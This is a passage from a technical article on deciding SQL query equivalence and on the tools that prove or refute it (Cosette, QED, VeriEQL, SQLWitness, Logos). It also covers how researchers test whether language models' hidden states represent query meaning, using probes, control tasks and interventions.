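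The limit it proves is 2^w|Q| rows, where |Q| is the number of patterns in the longer query and w is the largest number of *counting variables* in any one pattern. A counting variable is one whose different values add copies to the answer. The theorem covers conjunctive queries without comparisons such as < or <>, on tables without duplicate rows. In M, only the item is a counting variable, because M discards the price before counting. So w = 1, |Q| = 1 and the limit is two rows.

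A test table with one customer, one price and t different items shows where the 2 comes from. L returns the customer once and M returns t copies. The difference, t − 1, is zero when t = 1 but not when t = 2, so two rows are necessary and sufficient to tell L and M apart.

With more counting variables, the number of copies is a polynomial with one unknown per counting variable, which is the number of values that variable takes. If the queries agree under set semantics but not on the number of copies, one of them yields a test family on which the difference between their counts contains the product of all the unknowns. By an algebraic theorem of Noga Alon, that difference is non-zero at some point where every unknown is 1 or 2. Each counting variable therefore needs at most two values, so a pattern with w of them produces at most 2^w rows.

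Because w is an exponent, wide tables raise the limit quickly, but columns that neither query uses in a join, a comparison or the output can be merged into one. In an example with three tables, this lowers w from 6 to 3 and the limit from 192 rows to 24. Declared keys can lower the limit further. The paper leaves some cases open, including certain queries that count customers with at least one order when the schema declares keys.

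A refuter, a program that searches for counterexamples, normally can't prove that two queries are equivalent. With a limit of this kind, it can do so by checking every database up to the limit and finding no counterexample.

### The full language

SQL also has NOT EXISTS, which keeps a row only if an inner query finds nothing. Together with AND, OR and joins, it lets a query express any sentence of first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there is". Consider the sentence "there is an order, and for every order there is a more expensive one":

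```sql
SELECT 'yes' FROM Orders
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT * FROM Orders a WHERE NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT * FROM Orders b WHERE b.price > a.price))
```

This query returns nothing on any database, because every non-empty finite table of orders has a most expensive order. It is therefore equivalent to a query that can never return anything, such as one with the condition 1 = 0. Recognising this took a small argument about finite tables, but other sentences need much harder arguments.

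In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether some finite database makes it true. His proof uses sentences that describe the complete run of a computer program, with a table that records the contents of each memory cell at each step. A finite database can satisfy such a sentence only if the run ends. An algorithm that decided whether such a database exists would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 to be impossible.

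*Cosette* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) applies this result to SQL in a footnote. Take any sentence φ. Let Q1 return a row if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and let Q2 always return nothing. The two queries are equivalent exactly when no finite database makes φ true. An algorithm for deciding equivalence would answer Trakhtenbrot's question, so no such algorithm exists.

Undecidability limits proofs of equivalence more than proofs of non-equivalence. For queries that always finish and return a definite answer, an algorithm can run both queries on every finite database in order of size and stop at the first difference. If the queries are not equivalent, it will eventually find a counterexample, although this may take longer than a human lifetime. If they are equivalent, it runs forever. No procedure can eventually confirm every equivalence, because running it alongside this search would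 decide whether any two queries are equivalent, which undecidability rules out. So any prover that never errs will fail on some equivalent pairs, however much time it has.

The same reasoning rules out a general version of the 2^w|Q| limit. If a formula gave a sufficient database size for every pair of SQL queries, one could decide equivalence by searching all databases up to that size. For the full language, the size of the smallest counterexample can therefore grow faster with query length than any computable function.

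### Programs in general

For ordinary programs, the impossibility follows directly from the halting problem. Recall g, the Python function that computes n(n + 1)/2. Given any program P that takes no input, write a new function:

```python
def h(n):
    run(P)                  # ignore whatever P produces
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

If P halts, h returns what g returns; otherwise, h never returns. So h is equivalent to g exactly when P halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every P.

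Henry Rice generalised this in 1953. By *Rice's theorem*, no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any property that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour and that some programs have and others lack, such as "returns 0 for some input". The proof assumes that a program that never halts lacks the property (if it has the property, the proof uses the opposite one). If we replace the last line of h with any program that has the property, the new function has the property exactly when P halts.

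For programs, the search for a counterexample can fail too. On the input −1, the earlier function f runs forever and g returns 0. A person can see why f never stops, but an algorithm that only runs both functions never gets an output from f to compare with 0. For database queries, by contrast, the search will eventually find a difference if there is one.

### Why no model can represent meaning perfectly

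These results bear directly on what a language model could have inside it. Suppose that a model stored the meaning of queries perfectly, in the sense that two queries got the same vector exactly when they were equivalent. An argument in four premises shows that this is impossible for the full language:

1. A computer can calculate the vector for any query, because a model with fixed weights is a program.
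2. Two queries get the same vector exactly when they are equivalent.
3. A computer can check whether two vectors are identical, because each consists of finitely many numbers stored to finite precision.
4. No algorithm decides equivalence for all SQL queries.

Premises 1 to 3 give an algorithm for deciding equivalence by computing both vectors and comparing them. That contradicts premise 4. Premises 1 and 3 hold for any ordinary model and premise 4 is a theorem, so premise 2 must be false. The argument doesn't depend on the model's size, design or training data. Any other computable test that classified every pair correctly would lead to the same contradiction, including a looser one such as a cosine similarity above 0.9 or a probe that takes both vectors as input.

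A real model has a finite context window and a fixed vocabulary, so it can receive only finitely many queries. For any finite set of queries, a table listing the verdict for every pair is a correct algorithm, so the theorem does not rule out correct answers to all queries of up to, say, fifty tokens. But no algorithm can take any length and produce the correct table for it, since that would decide equivalence. And for any trustworthy proof system, the tables for long enough queries include correct entries that the system cannot prove.

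A vector's finite size also limits how many meanings it can distinguish. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each can take 2^32,768 different values. There are more strings of 7,000 lower-case letters than that, and putting each one in the condition item = '...' makes a query with a different meaning. Some of these simple queries would therefore have to share a vector. A model that keeps a separate hidden state for each token has more room, so this limit applies to representing a query as one vector, not to the model as a whole.

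The argument does not rule out maps that err in only one direction. A map can give different vectors to all inequivalent queries while sometimes separating equivalent ones. The plain text of the query does this, and text with standardized spacing and capitalization separates slightly fewer equivalent queries. A map can also give the same vector to all equivalent queries while sometimes merging inequivalent ones. Recording each query's answers on a thousand fixed databases does this, because two inequivalent queries may agree on all thousand. Adding databases removes some of these errors but, for the full language, never all of them. A map can also be right about most pairs, although "most" means little unless the collection of queries is specified. This objection succeeds, so the question becomes how much of a query's meaning a model keeps, and for which queries.

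The remaining objection is that the code people write may avoid the hard cases. Chu and colleagues accept that no automated prover for SQL will be complete, yet their prover settled many practical queries, including some with subqueries and aggregates. For conjunctive queries under set semantics, premise 4 is false, and a perfect map exists. It computes the query's core, renames the core's variables in a standard way and encodes the result as a list of numbers of whatever length is needed.

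If such a map could be computed for every conjunctive query in polynomial time, however, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the query's length, comparing two results would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. P would then equal NP, which most computer scientists think unlikely. The work a standard language model does in reading a query once grows roughly with the square of the query's length. So unless P equals NP, no model that reads each query once can be perfect on conjunctive queries of every length. The hard instances look like map-colouring puzzles with dozens of interlocking joins. For pairs as short as J and K, the search for a homomorphism takes only a few steps, and neither undecidability nor NP-completeness gives any reason for a model to fail to represent what the queries mean.

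## Programs that prove or refute equivalence

No program can classify every pair of SQL queries correctly, because their equivalence is undecidable, but a program can avoid wrong answers by sometimes giving none. Cosette, the prover that Chu and colleagues presented in 2017, takes two queries and returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unknown". It returns "equivalent" only if it finds a proof that covers every database, "inequivalent" only if it finds a counterexample, and "unknown" if it finds neither.

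Cosette has two halves. It first uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of conditions true, to look for a small database on which the two queries give different answers. If time runs out, it passes the queries to Coq, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs step by step. In the 2017 design, the solver can only refute equivalence, and all the proving happens in Coq. Later papers often use the name "Cosette" for only one half. He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, tested the solver half under that name, while Wang, Pan and Cheung (2024), in *QED*, describe only the algebraic half, which uses Coq.

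### Counting copies with algebra

The algebraic method turns a query into a function that gives the number of copies of each row in its answer. Write Orders(t) for the number of copies of row t in the Orders table, which is 0 if t is absent. A condition P becomes [P], which is 1 if P is true and 0 otherwise. WHERE multiplies a count by [P], a join multiplies the counts of two tables, and UNION ALL adds them. Picking out a column means summing over all rows that share a value in it. For query A, which returns the customers who ordered a pen at a price of 10, this gives:

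A(x) = Σₜ [t.cust = x] × [t.item = 'pen'] × [t.price = 10] × Orders(t)

The sum runs over every possible row t. In the four-row table, only Ana's row meets the conditions on item and price, so A(Ana) = 1 and A(x) = 0 for every other name.

Query B has an inner query, I, that filters by price. The outer query then uses I in place of a table:

I(u) = [u.price = 10] × Orders(u)

B(x) = Σᵤ [u.cust = x] × [u.item = 'pen'] × I(u)

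Substituting the first line into the second gives a product of the same four factors as in A, with u in place of t. Renaming u to t makes the two expressions identical, which proves A and B equivalent on all databases. If B filtered by item first, its factors would be in a different order, but sorting them would still make the expressions match.

Query C has OR where A has AND. Adding [t.item = 'pen'] and [t.price = 10] would count Ana's order twice, because it meets both conditions. The algebra therefore has an operation ‖m‖, called squash, which gives 0 if m is 0 and 1 if m is anything larger:

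C(x) = Σₜ [t.cust = x] × ‖[t.item = 'pen'] + [t.price = 10]‖ × Orders(t)

No valid rule turns A's expression into C's. But when a program that only rewrites expressions fails to turn one into the other, the failure doesn't show whether the queries differ or the program lacks a rule, so in general it has to return "unknown".

DISTINCT is also a squash. K lists the customer of every order, and J joins Orders to itself on the customer. If K(x) = n and there are no NULLs, then J(x) = n × n. With DISTINCT in both queries, the counts become ‖n‖ and ‖n × n‖. These are equal by two rules of the algebra, ‖n × n‖ = ‖n‖ × ‖n‖ and ‖n‖ × ‖n‖ = ‖n‖, so the queries with DISTINCT are equivalent.

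These rules come from Chu, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Foundations and Algorithms for Deciding Semantic Equivalences of SQL Queries*. Their prover, UDP, replaced Cosette's elaborate mathematical foundation with a short list of identities, and it also expresses schema constraints as identities. If cust is a key of Orders, for example, then:

[s.cust = t.cust] × Orders(s) × Orders(t) = [s = t] × Orders(s)

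Applying this identity to J removes one of the two copies of Orders and leaves K, so the queries are equivalent even without DISTINCT. UDP proved 62 of 68 correct rewrite rules from research papers and from Calcite, an open-source query-processing framework. It also correctly failed to prove one faulty rule. For unions of conjunctive queries, under either set or bag semantics, its algorithm finds a proof whenever the queries are equivalent, so for these queries a failure does mean that they are not equivalent.

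Outside that class, UDP depends heavily on how conditions are written. For example, Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot match a + b = 0 with a = −b. Their own prover, QED, passes such comparisons to an SMT solver, a constraint solver with built-in rules for arithmetic and other theories. The older prover SPES also uses an SMT solver, but it first applies a fixed set of rewrite rules to put both queries into a standard form, so anyone who relies on SPES has to trust those rules. Ke and colleagues describe SQLSolver as reducing the counting expressions to whole-number arithmetic in which unknowns are never multiplied together.

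One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows what else QED adds. Translated to Orders, it needs a second table, Members(name), in which each name is unique. GROUP BY cust produces one total per customer:

```sql
SELECT cust, SUM(price) FROM Orders JOIN Members ON cust = name GROUP BY cust

SELECT cust, total FROM
  (SELECT cust, SUM(price) AS total FROM Orders GROUP BY cust) s
  JOIN Members ON cust = name
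```

One query removes non-members before adding up the prices, and the other removes them afterward. The queries are equivalent, but a prover that compares the inputs to the two sums in isolation can't show this, because one sum takes only members' orders and the other takes all orders. QED compares the sums only for customers who appear in Members, since no one else appears in either result, and for those customers the inputs are the same.

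In 2024, QED proved equivalence for 299 of 444 query pairs from Calcite's tests (67 percent) and 979 of 1,287 from the database system CockroachDB (76 percent). Wang and colleagues report that this was more than twice as many as the best earlier prover.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

VeriEQL, He and colleagues' program, works from the other direction. It fixes a bound n and searches all databases with up to n rows per table, without listing them. For A and C with n = 1, the steps are:

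1. VeriEQL creates one row with an unknown customer c, item i and price p, plus a mark for whether the row is present. This row stands for every Orders table with at most one row. Each unknown also carries a flag that makes it NULL.
2. It adds the schema's constraints as conditions on the unknowns.
3. It translates each query into conditions. A returns c exactly when the row is present and both i = 'pen' and p = 10 are true. C returns c when the row is present and at least one of them is true.
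4. It adds the condition that the two answers differ, either in their number of rows or in the number of copies of some row.
5. It asks an SMT solver for values that meet all the conditions.

The solver can return i = 'pen' and p = 12, which is Ben's order and refutes the equivalence. For A and B, step 4 requires i = 'pen' and p = 10 to be both true and false, so no solution exists. VeriEQL then tries n = 2, n = 3 and so on until it runs out of time.

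If every order has a customer, J and K agree on all one-row tables, so the solver finds no difference until the bound n reaches 2. The computation grows quickly with the bound, because joining two tables of n unknown rows creates n² unknown rows. Cosette's solver half also enlarges its tables in rounds. For the COUNT bug, the faulty rewrite from the section on meaning, it found a counterexample in the second round, after enlarging the table of parts from one row to two.

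He and colleagues ran VeriEQL for up to ten minutes on each of 24,455 pairs of queries. Nearly all the pairs came from LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, and matched a user's accepted solution with a correct reference query. VeriEQL refuted 14.9 percent of the LeetCode pairs, reported 62.1 percent as "checked" and could not process the rest. The researchers ran the queries in MySQL and confirmed 3,584 of VeriEQL's 3,586 counterexamples. The other two exposed a bug in MySQL.

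VeriEQL's results depended heavily on the schema's constraints. When He and colleagues removed them from its input, it produced 11,390 counterexamples, but only 2,754 were databases that the real schema allowed and on which the two queries gave different answers.

### Testing on a real system, and proofs that respect row order

Two programs from 2026 address weaknesses of the earlier ones. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* presents SQLWitness, which tries to show that two queries are not equivalent. It fills small tables with random values, runs both queries on the actual database system and compares the results, so it doesn't need a mathematical model of SQL.

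SQLWitness chooses its values from the queries. For A and C, the pool of texts would hold 'pen', NULL and two arbitrary words. The pool of numbers would hold 0, 1, NULL, the price in the queries (10) and its neighbours (9 and 11). A and C differ on a row that meets exactly one of the two conditions, which is true of 8 of the 24 combinations of item and price. A random row therefore separates A from C one time in three.

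For a pair like A and B, SQLWitness stops after 19 rounds in a row in which no condition comes out true, false or unknown for the first time, and it reports the pair as "potentially equivalent". On 26,665 pairs in four dialects of SQL, it took 0.12 seconds per pair on average and refuted more pairs than any of the four tools it was compared with. Among 1,111 pairs that at least one of three tools had refuted, SQLWitness refuted 923 in all ten of its runs and 50 in none. It missed one pair that sorted by longitude in one query and by the absolute value of longitude in the other, because the pool held no negative numbers.

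In Ke and colleagues' Logos, a language model writes a proof that two queries are or are not equivalent. The proof is written in Rocq (formerly Coq), which checks every step, and Logos accepts the model's judgment only if the proof passes. Logos can handle ORDER BY and LIMIT because it compares all the answers that each query permits. To refute equivalence, it has to prove that one query permits an answer that the other does not.

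Logos settled 338 of 389 pairs, finding 243 equivalent and 95 not. SQLSolver settled 249, QED 213 and Cosette 50. Logos was much slower than QED, taking a median of about an hour for each pair it settled, against 1.4 seconds for QED.

### What goes wrong when verdicts become labels

A study of hidden states needs many pairs labelled "equivalent" or "not equivalent", and these programs are the obvious source. However, their verdicts need careful interpretation, starting with VeriEQL's "checked". He et al. gave this verdict to any pair for which the solver had finished at least n = 1 without finding a difference. J and K would have received it if the solver had run out of time after the one-row check.

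*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* reports that a fifth of the "checked" pairs in one part of VeriEQL's evaluation are not equivalent. The figure comes from He and colleagues' inspection of 64 pairs from earlier research papers. VeriEQL had marked 34 of them "checked", and by hand He and colleagues found 27 equivalent and 7 not. Two of the seven need more than a thousand rows to tell apart. In one of these, both queries list airlines with more than 1,000 flights in a group, but one groups flights by year, month and day of the month, and the other only by day of the month. Both return nothing until some group has more than 1,000 flights. VeriEQL raises its bound one row at a time and did not reach that size in ten minutes. An extended version of Cosette refuted both pairs because it tries some larger databases early.

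The error rate for ordinary queries is probably lower than a fifth. He and colleagues also inspected 50 "checked" pairs from LeetCode and found all 50 equivalent. But even if that sample was random, the result is compatible with an error rate of almost 6 percent, or nearly 900 of the LeetCode pairs.

Discarding every doubtful pair creates a different problem, because "unknown" pairs are not a random sample. Ke and colleagues' results by source show which pairs would survive:

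| Source of pairs | Pairs | Median operations per query | Logos | SQLSolver | QED | Cosette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 30 | 6 | 28 | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| Calcite tests | 236 | 6 | 227 | 183 | 156 | 36 |
| Real applications (WeTune) | 50 | 9.5 | 34 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| TPC-H benchmark | 22 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| DSB benchmark | 37 | 22 | 24 | 9 | 19 | 0 |
| TPC-DS benchmark | 14 | 34.5 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

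QED cannot refute equivalence, so part of its shortfall may come from pairs that are not equivalent. The trend holds for the other programs too. If a researcher kept only the pairs that SQLSolver settled, the share from Calcite would rise from 61 to 73 percent, and the share from real applications would fall from 13 to 6 percent. With Cosette, only Calcite tests and examples from papers would remain.

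An algebraic prover succeeds when reordering, renaming and a few other rules make two expressions match. The pairs it labels "equivalent" are therefore likely to differ in ways that tidying the text can remove. A model that stored only a tidied version of each query could score well on these pairs without representing what the queries return. This bias is a more serious problem for testing whether models represent meaning than a shortage of hard cases would be.

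Taking the "equivalent" and "not equivalent" labels from different programs can give a probe another cue. QED treats LIMIT as an operation with no known meaning, while SQLWitness runs it. If QED supplied the "equivalent" labels and SQLWitness the "not equivalent" ones, most labelled pairs with LIMIT would be "not equivalent", so a probe could do well by detecting the word LIMIT.

Programs also disagree because they model different languages. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* gives two queries for the average age in a department, one with AVG(age) and one with SUM(age)/COUNT(age). For employees aged 20 and 21, PostgreSQL and SQLite return 20.5 for the first query and 20 for the second, because they drop the fraction when dividing whole numbers. MySQL returns 20.5 for both, and SQL Server returns 20 for both. VeriEQL classifies the pair as equivalent, which is wrong for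 PostgreSQL and SQLite.

NULL produces similar conflicts. QED and VeriEQL model NULLs, but UDP does not, and Cosette assumes that no column contains one. J and K with DISTINCT are equivalent by the algebraic proof above, but VeriEQL's method can refute their equivalence if the schema allows a NULL customer.

SQLWitness and Logos can give opposite verdicts on queries that apply LIMIT to tied rows, because they define equivalence differently. SQLWitness counts two queries as different if the database system returns different results for them, even when both results are permitted for both queries. Logos would classify the same pair as equivalent.

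Some verdicts are wrong. On the 64 pairs from research papers, the extended version of Cosette produced 33 counterexamples, of which He and colleagues could confirm only 17. VeriEQL has also judged a pair much like A and C equivalent, although one query had the condition name = 'a' and the other had name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'. The method described above would catch that difference. Secondhand descriptions of the tools are not always reliable either. The evaluation of SQLWitness excludes QED because it does not support foreign keys, the constraints that link one table's rows to another's, but Wang and colleagues list them among the constraints QED handles.

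### Which labels to trust

The label "not equivalent" is easier to establish than "equivalent". It requires a database that satisfies the schema and makes the two queries return different answers on the system under study. Anyone can rerun the queries to check this, so it doesn't matter which program found the database. But if the queries' answers depend on ties or on unspecified row order, only a proof like those of Logos is enough.

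A pair should be labeled "equivalent" only if a prover such as QED or Logos has proved it equivalent without a size limit, under the study's schema and its treatment of NULLs and duplicates. A Logos proof is stronger evidence because Rocq has checked it, although an error in translating the SQL into Rocq would still go unnoticed. Running SQLWitness on each proved pair adds a fraction of a second and tests that translation against a real system. If SQLWitness finds a counterexample, one of the two tools has a bug or they are using different definitions, and the pair should stay unlabeled until someone finds out which.

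"Checked" and "potentially equivalent" should count as "unknown" unless theory guarantees that the search was large enough. A and B each use Orders once, so one row is enough if the table has no duplicate rows or NULLs, and VeriEQL's search with n = 1 is then a proof.

Dropping the unknown pairs still introduces bias. Researchers can reduce it by running Logos on those pairs, and can report which kinds of query remain unsettled. With short queries, they can avoid most of it by choosing the kind of query before they collect any pairs. UDP's algorithm is complete for unions of conjunctive queries. Wang and colleagues describe a broader class, with more general WHERE conditions, for which QED's algorithm is complete as long as its solver always returns an answer. Within such a class, every pair can be labeled, however differently its two queries are worded.

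## What it means for a model to represent meaning

Provers and refuters can settle which queries mean the same thing. Whether a language model represents that meaning depends on the definition of "represents", a word researchers use for claims of very different strength. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes a range from extracting a correlated signal to steering the model by editing that signal. Another question is whether programs with the same meaning get similar hidden states.

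### Four claims

Let h(Q) be the hidden state at the last token of a query Q, and let d be the distance between two hidden states. Let m(Q) be a semantic property of Q, which in the examples below is whether Q returns Ben when run on the four-row Orders table. Its value is "no" for A and B and "yes" for C. Let out(Q; m ← v) be the model's reply to a question about m after a researcher edits the hidden state to give m the value v.

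| Claim | In words | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe g recovers the property from the states of new queries | g(h(Q)) = m(Q) for nearly all new Q |
| Invariant | Equivalent queries get nearby states | if Q1 ≡ Q2, then d(h(Q1), h(Q2)) ≤ ε |
| Discriminating | Inequivalent queries get distant states, however alike they look | if Q1 ≢ Q2, then d(h(Q1), h(Q2)) ≥ δ, where δ > ε |
| Used | Changing the state changes the output as the semantics predicts | out(Q; m ← v) = v |

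If the model uses m, an edit that turns A's "no" into "yes" should make it answer that query A returns Ben. A more demanding test is to ask the model whether the query returns anyone who paid more than 10. The correct answer for A is no, but Ben paid 12, so the edit should change the model's answer to yes.

The distances need a scale, because ε can't be zero. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in language models of the usual design, two different texts almost surely get different last-token states, both before and after training. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two texts with the same state. (The proof treats the numbers in a state as infinitely precise, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier point that a vector of finite size must eventually repeat.) So even A and B have different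 states, and "nearby" has to mean something like "much closer than two unrelated queries of the same length".

Philosophers have proposed similar requirements. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a direction in the hidden states of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction responds to many descriptions of the bridge in different languages, and only that bridge produces its strongest responses. When researchers amplified it, the model answered a question about high-calorie food with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." Beckmann and Queloz argue that the response to descriptions alone would not have been enough to show that the direction represents this bridge, since it might have stood for bridges or landmarks in general.

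Any one of the four claims can hold while the other three fail, at least if the probe computes only weighted sums. A model could store m in one number among thousands, fill the rest of the state with the wording, and never use that number in later layers. Then m would be decodable, but A would lie near C and far from B, and editing the number would change nothing. A model that gave every query the same state would satisfy only the invariance claim. A model that gave each text its own random vector would be discriminating, since random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly all far apart, but A would be as far from B as from C, and a probe could not decode m for new queries.

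As an example of a property that is only used, suppose a model stores m as two numbers, each +1 or −1. The signs are equal for "yes" and opposite for "no", and later layers multiply the two numbers. Flipping one sign reverses the reply, but no weighted sum of the numbers separates "yes" from "no". The distance between two pairs also doesn't show whether the queries are equivalent. Two equivalent queries that return Ben may get (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), which are further apart than any "yes" pair is from any "no" pair. Two inequivalent queries that agree about Ben may get the same pair.

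Real models show both kinds of gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a model's judgments of true and false statements. Removing features of the hidden state that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped 13 to 27 percent of the judgments, depending on how many features were removed. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing the same number at random flipped 1 percent. For code, *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe could read a program's result about eleven layers before the model's remaining layers could produce it without access to the code.

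*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the opposite gap. Nadaf added vectors to hidden states to make models carry out word tasks such as forming the past tense. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this worked more than a tenth of the time, even though the model's own output step, applied to the intermediate layers, almost never ranked the right answer in its top ten. A small neural network recovered the answer in five of those ten combinations, and no decoder that Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five. But the vectors came from separate prompts with worked examples, so the results show that later layers respond to a certain direction, not that the model's ordinary states carry information along it.

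### Three imagined models

Suppose that one model, the transcript model, stores the text of each query word for word. Its transcript of A differs from its transcript of C in 1 place and from that of B in 14.

The tidying model applies three fixed rewrite rules before it stores the text. It merges an inner SELECT * into the outer query, drops temporary table names, and puts conditions joined by AND in alphabetical order. These rules turn B into A, word for word, and leave C unchanged.

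The answer model computes what each query returns on a fixed collection of tables and stores the results. If the collection includes the four-row table, the model stores "Ana" for queries A and B, and "Ana, Ben, Cleo" for query C.

| Model | Decodable | Invariant (A near B) | Discriminating (A far from C) | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | yes, if the probe can evaluate the text | no | no | no |
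| Tidying | yes, if the probe can evaluate the text | yes | no, one word apart | no |
| Answer | yes | yes | yes | yes, if later layers read the stored results |

The transcript and tidying models have a "no" under "used" because their states have no part that holds m separately from the words. A researcher can replace AND with OR in the transcript of A, and the reply will change correctly if later layers evaluate the text, but this is the same as giving the model query C. The researcher also can't make the same edit to B, which contains no AND.

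The tidying model puts A closer to B than to C, so it passes the comparison that seemed natural at the start, although it stores nothing about which customers a query returns. It fails on rewrites that its rules don't cover. For example, it would store the equivalent condition NOT (item <> 'pen' OR price <> 10) as a quite different text. Someone could add a rule for NOT, and then for the next case. For conjunctive queries under set semantics, reducing every query to its core would even cover every equivalent rewrite. Tidying therefore differs from representing meaning in how many equivalent rewrites it covers, and a test that uses only familiar rewrites doesn't show which one a model does.

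The answer model errs in the other direction, because it merges inequivalent queries that happen to agree on every table in its collection.

### The syntactic record problem

A strong enough probe succeeds even on the transcript model. The transcript contains the whole query, and evaluating a query on one fixed table is a routine calculation, regardless of theoretical results about equivalence in general. Because the probe is trained on correct answers, it can learn to do this calculation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The hidden states may therefore hold only the text, while the probe derives the semantics. Jin and Rinard call this explanation of a high probe score the *syntactic record*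 hypothesis.

The probe doesn't have to be very strong. Consider queries with the condition item = X AND price = Y, or the same with OR, where a query scores one point each for containing 'pen', 12 and OR. Ben ordered a pen at 12, so an AND query returns him if it contains both 'pen' and 12, and an OR query returns him if it contains either. In both cases, the query returns Ben exactly when it scores at least 2. A and B score 1 and C scores 2. The score is a weighted sum of the words, which the simplest kind of probe can learn from a transcript.

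Nor is a complete record just a thought experiment. Nikolaou and colleagues' method reconstructs the exact input from the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer. An earlier argument came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. A model computes its states from the text alone, so they can't contain more information about m than the text does. If every text gets its own states, they can't contain less either:

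I(m; states) = I(m; text)

So every such model, trained or not, "contains the information" about what a query returns. Models can differ in how much computation it takes to extract that information, and in whether the model or the probe does that computation.

### Safeguards for probes

Hewitt and Liang's safeguard is the *control task*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label out of 45, so that "dog" might be 17 wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. ELMo can't have learned them, so the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

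| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with an inner layer of 1,000 numbers | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with an inner layer of 10 numbers | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network did barely better on the real task, but it could memorise far more. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

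However, control tasks test the wrong ability when the question is about the meaning of code. A probe needs a rule to work out the answer from a transcript, and random labels follow no rule. If each query had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new queries, so the probe that counts Ben's points would have high selectivity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels among whole sequences in this way on three formal tasks, one of which was to track whether a count is even or odd. The control probes did no better than guessing, which is expected whether the model or the real probe does the calculating. Jin and Rinard reject random labels for a related reason, which is that they destroy the program's structure along with its meaning. Their control keeps the structure and changes what the commands do.

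Control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when the same probing methods ran on a randomly initialised model.

A randomised model can serve as the baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent social responses in a dead fish, compared trained networks with 100 randomised copies. In BERT, another early language model, probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. In a small Pythia model, the vectors for place names already partly predicted the places' latitude and longitude before the first layer (R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction). Randomised layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised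 it slightly.

An untrained network also represents different texts differently, so it can serve as a rough baseline for what a probe can read from a record of the text alone. If a probe does better on the trained model, training has contributed something, but that may be only a more readable record of the text, for example one in which AND and OR are easy to pick out at the last token.

Restricting the probe to weighted sums doesn't solve the problem either, as the point count for Ben shows, and such a probe would miss a property stored as whether two values have the same sign. Pimentel and colleagues argued against any such limits, because the best-performing probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. But they also proved that the model's representation contains the same amount of this information as the text, and they conclude that the field needs a definition of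 ease of extraction. If a small probe succeeds, that is at least evidence that little work remained to be done. The kind of query in the test matters more than the size of the probe. NOT (item <> 'pen' OR price <> 10) scores 2 on the point count for Ben but returns only Ana, so queries with NOT would expose a probe that relies on the count, provided it had never trained on them.

### Comparing distances and editing states

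Comparing distances between states requires no trained probe, so it avoids the worry that the probe, rather than the model, computed the meaning. A researcher can check at each layer whether A is closer to B, which shares its meaning, or to C, which shares its wording. If A is closer to C in the first layers and to B in later ones, the model has brought A and B together, though it may only have removed superficial differences in how they are written. Raw distances are also hard to compare between layers, since Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distances between different texts grew with depth in a small GPT-2 model.

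Causal interventions test the remaining claim, that the model uses the property. In an *interchange intervention*, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies part of the state from one run into the other and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The researcher must first find the right part, usually by fitting a map from the state to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map is unrestricted, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different states. On the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person receiving something, their maps reached 100 percent accuracy with randomly initialised language models that could not do the task at all.

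The syntactic record problem thus returns, because the map can derive the meaning from a record of the syntax, just as the probe could. Sutter and colleagues note that requiring the map to be linear removes the problem, but the result then depends on the assumption that the model stores information linearly.

An intervention that doesn't change a model's output is also inconclusive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input into two places and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. The network uses both copies, but deleting one doesn't change the output because the other is enough. *Refit the Probe* similarly warns that deleting a single direction doesn't test whether the model needs the property.

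### When probe scores do not predict behaviour

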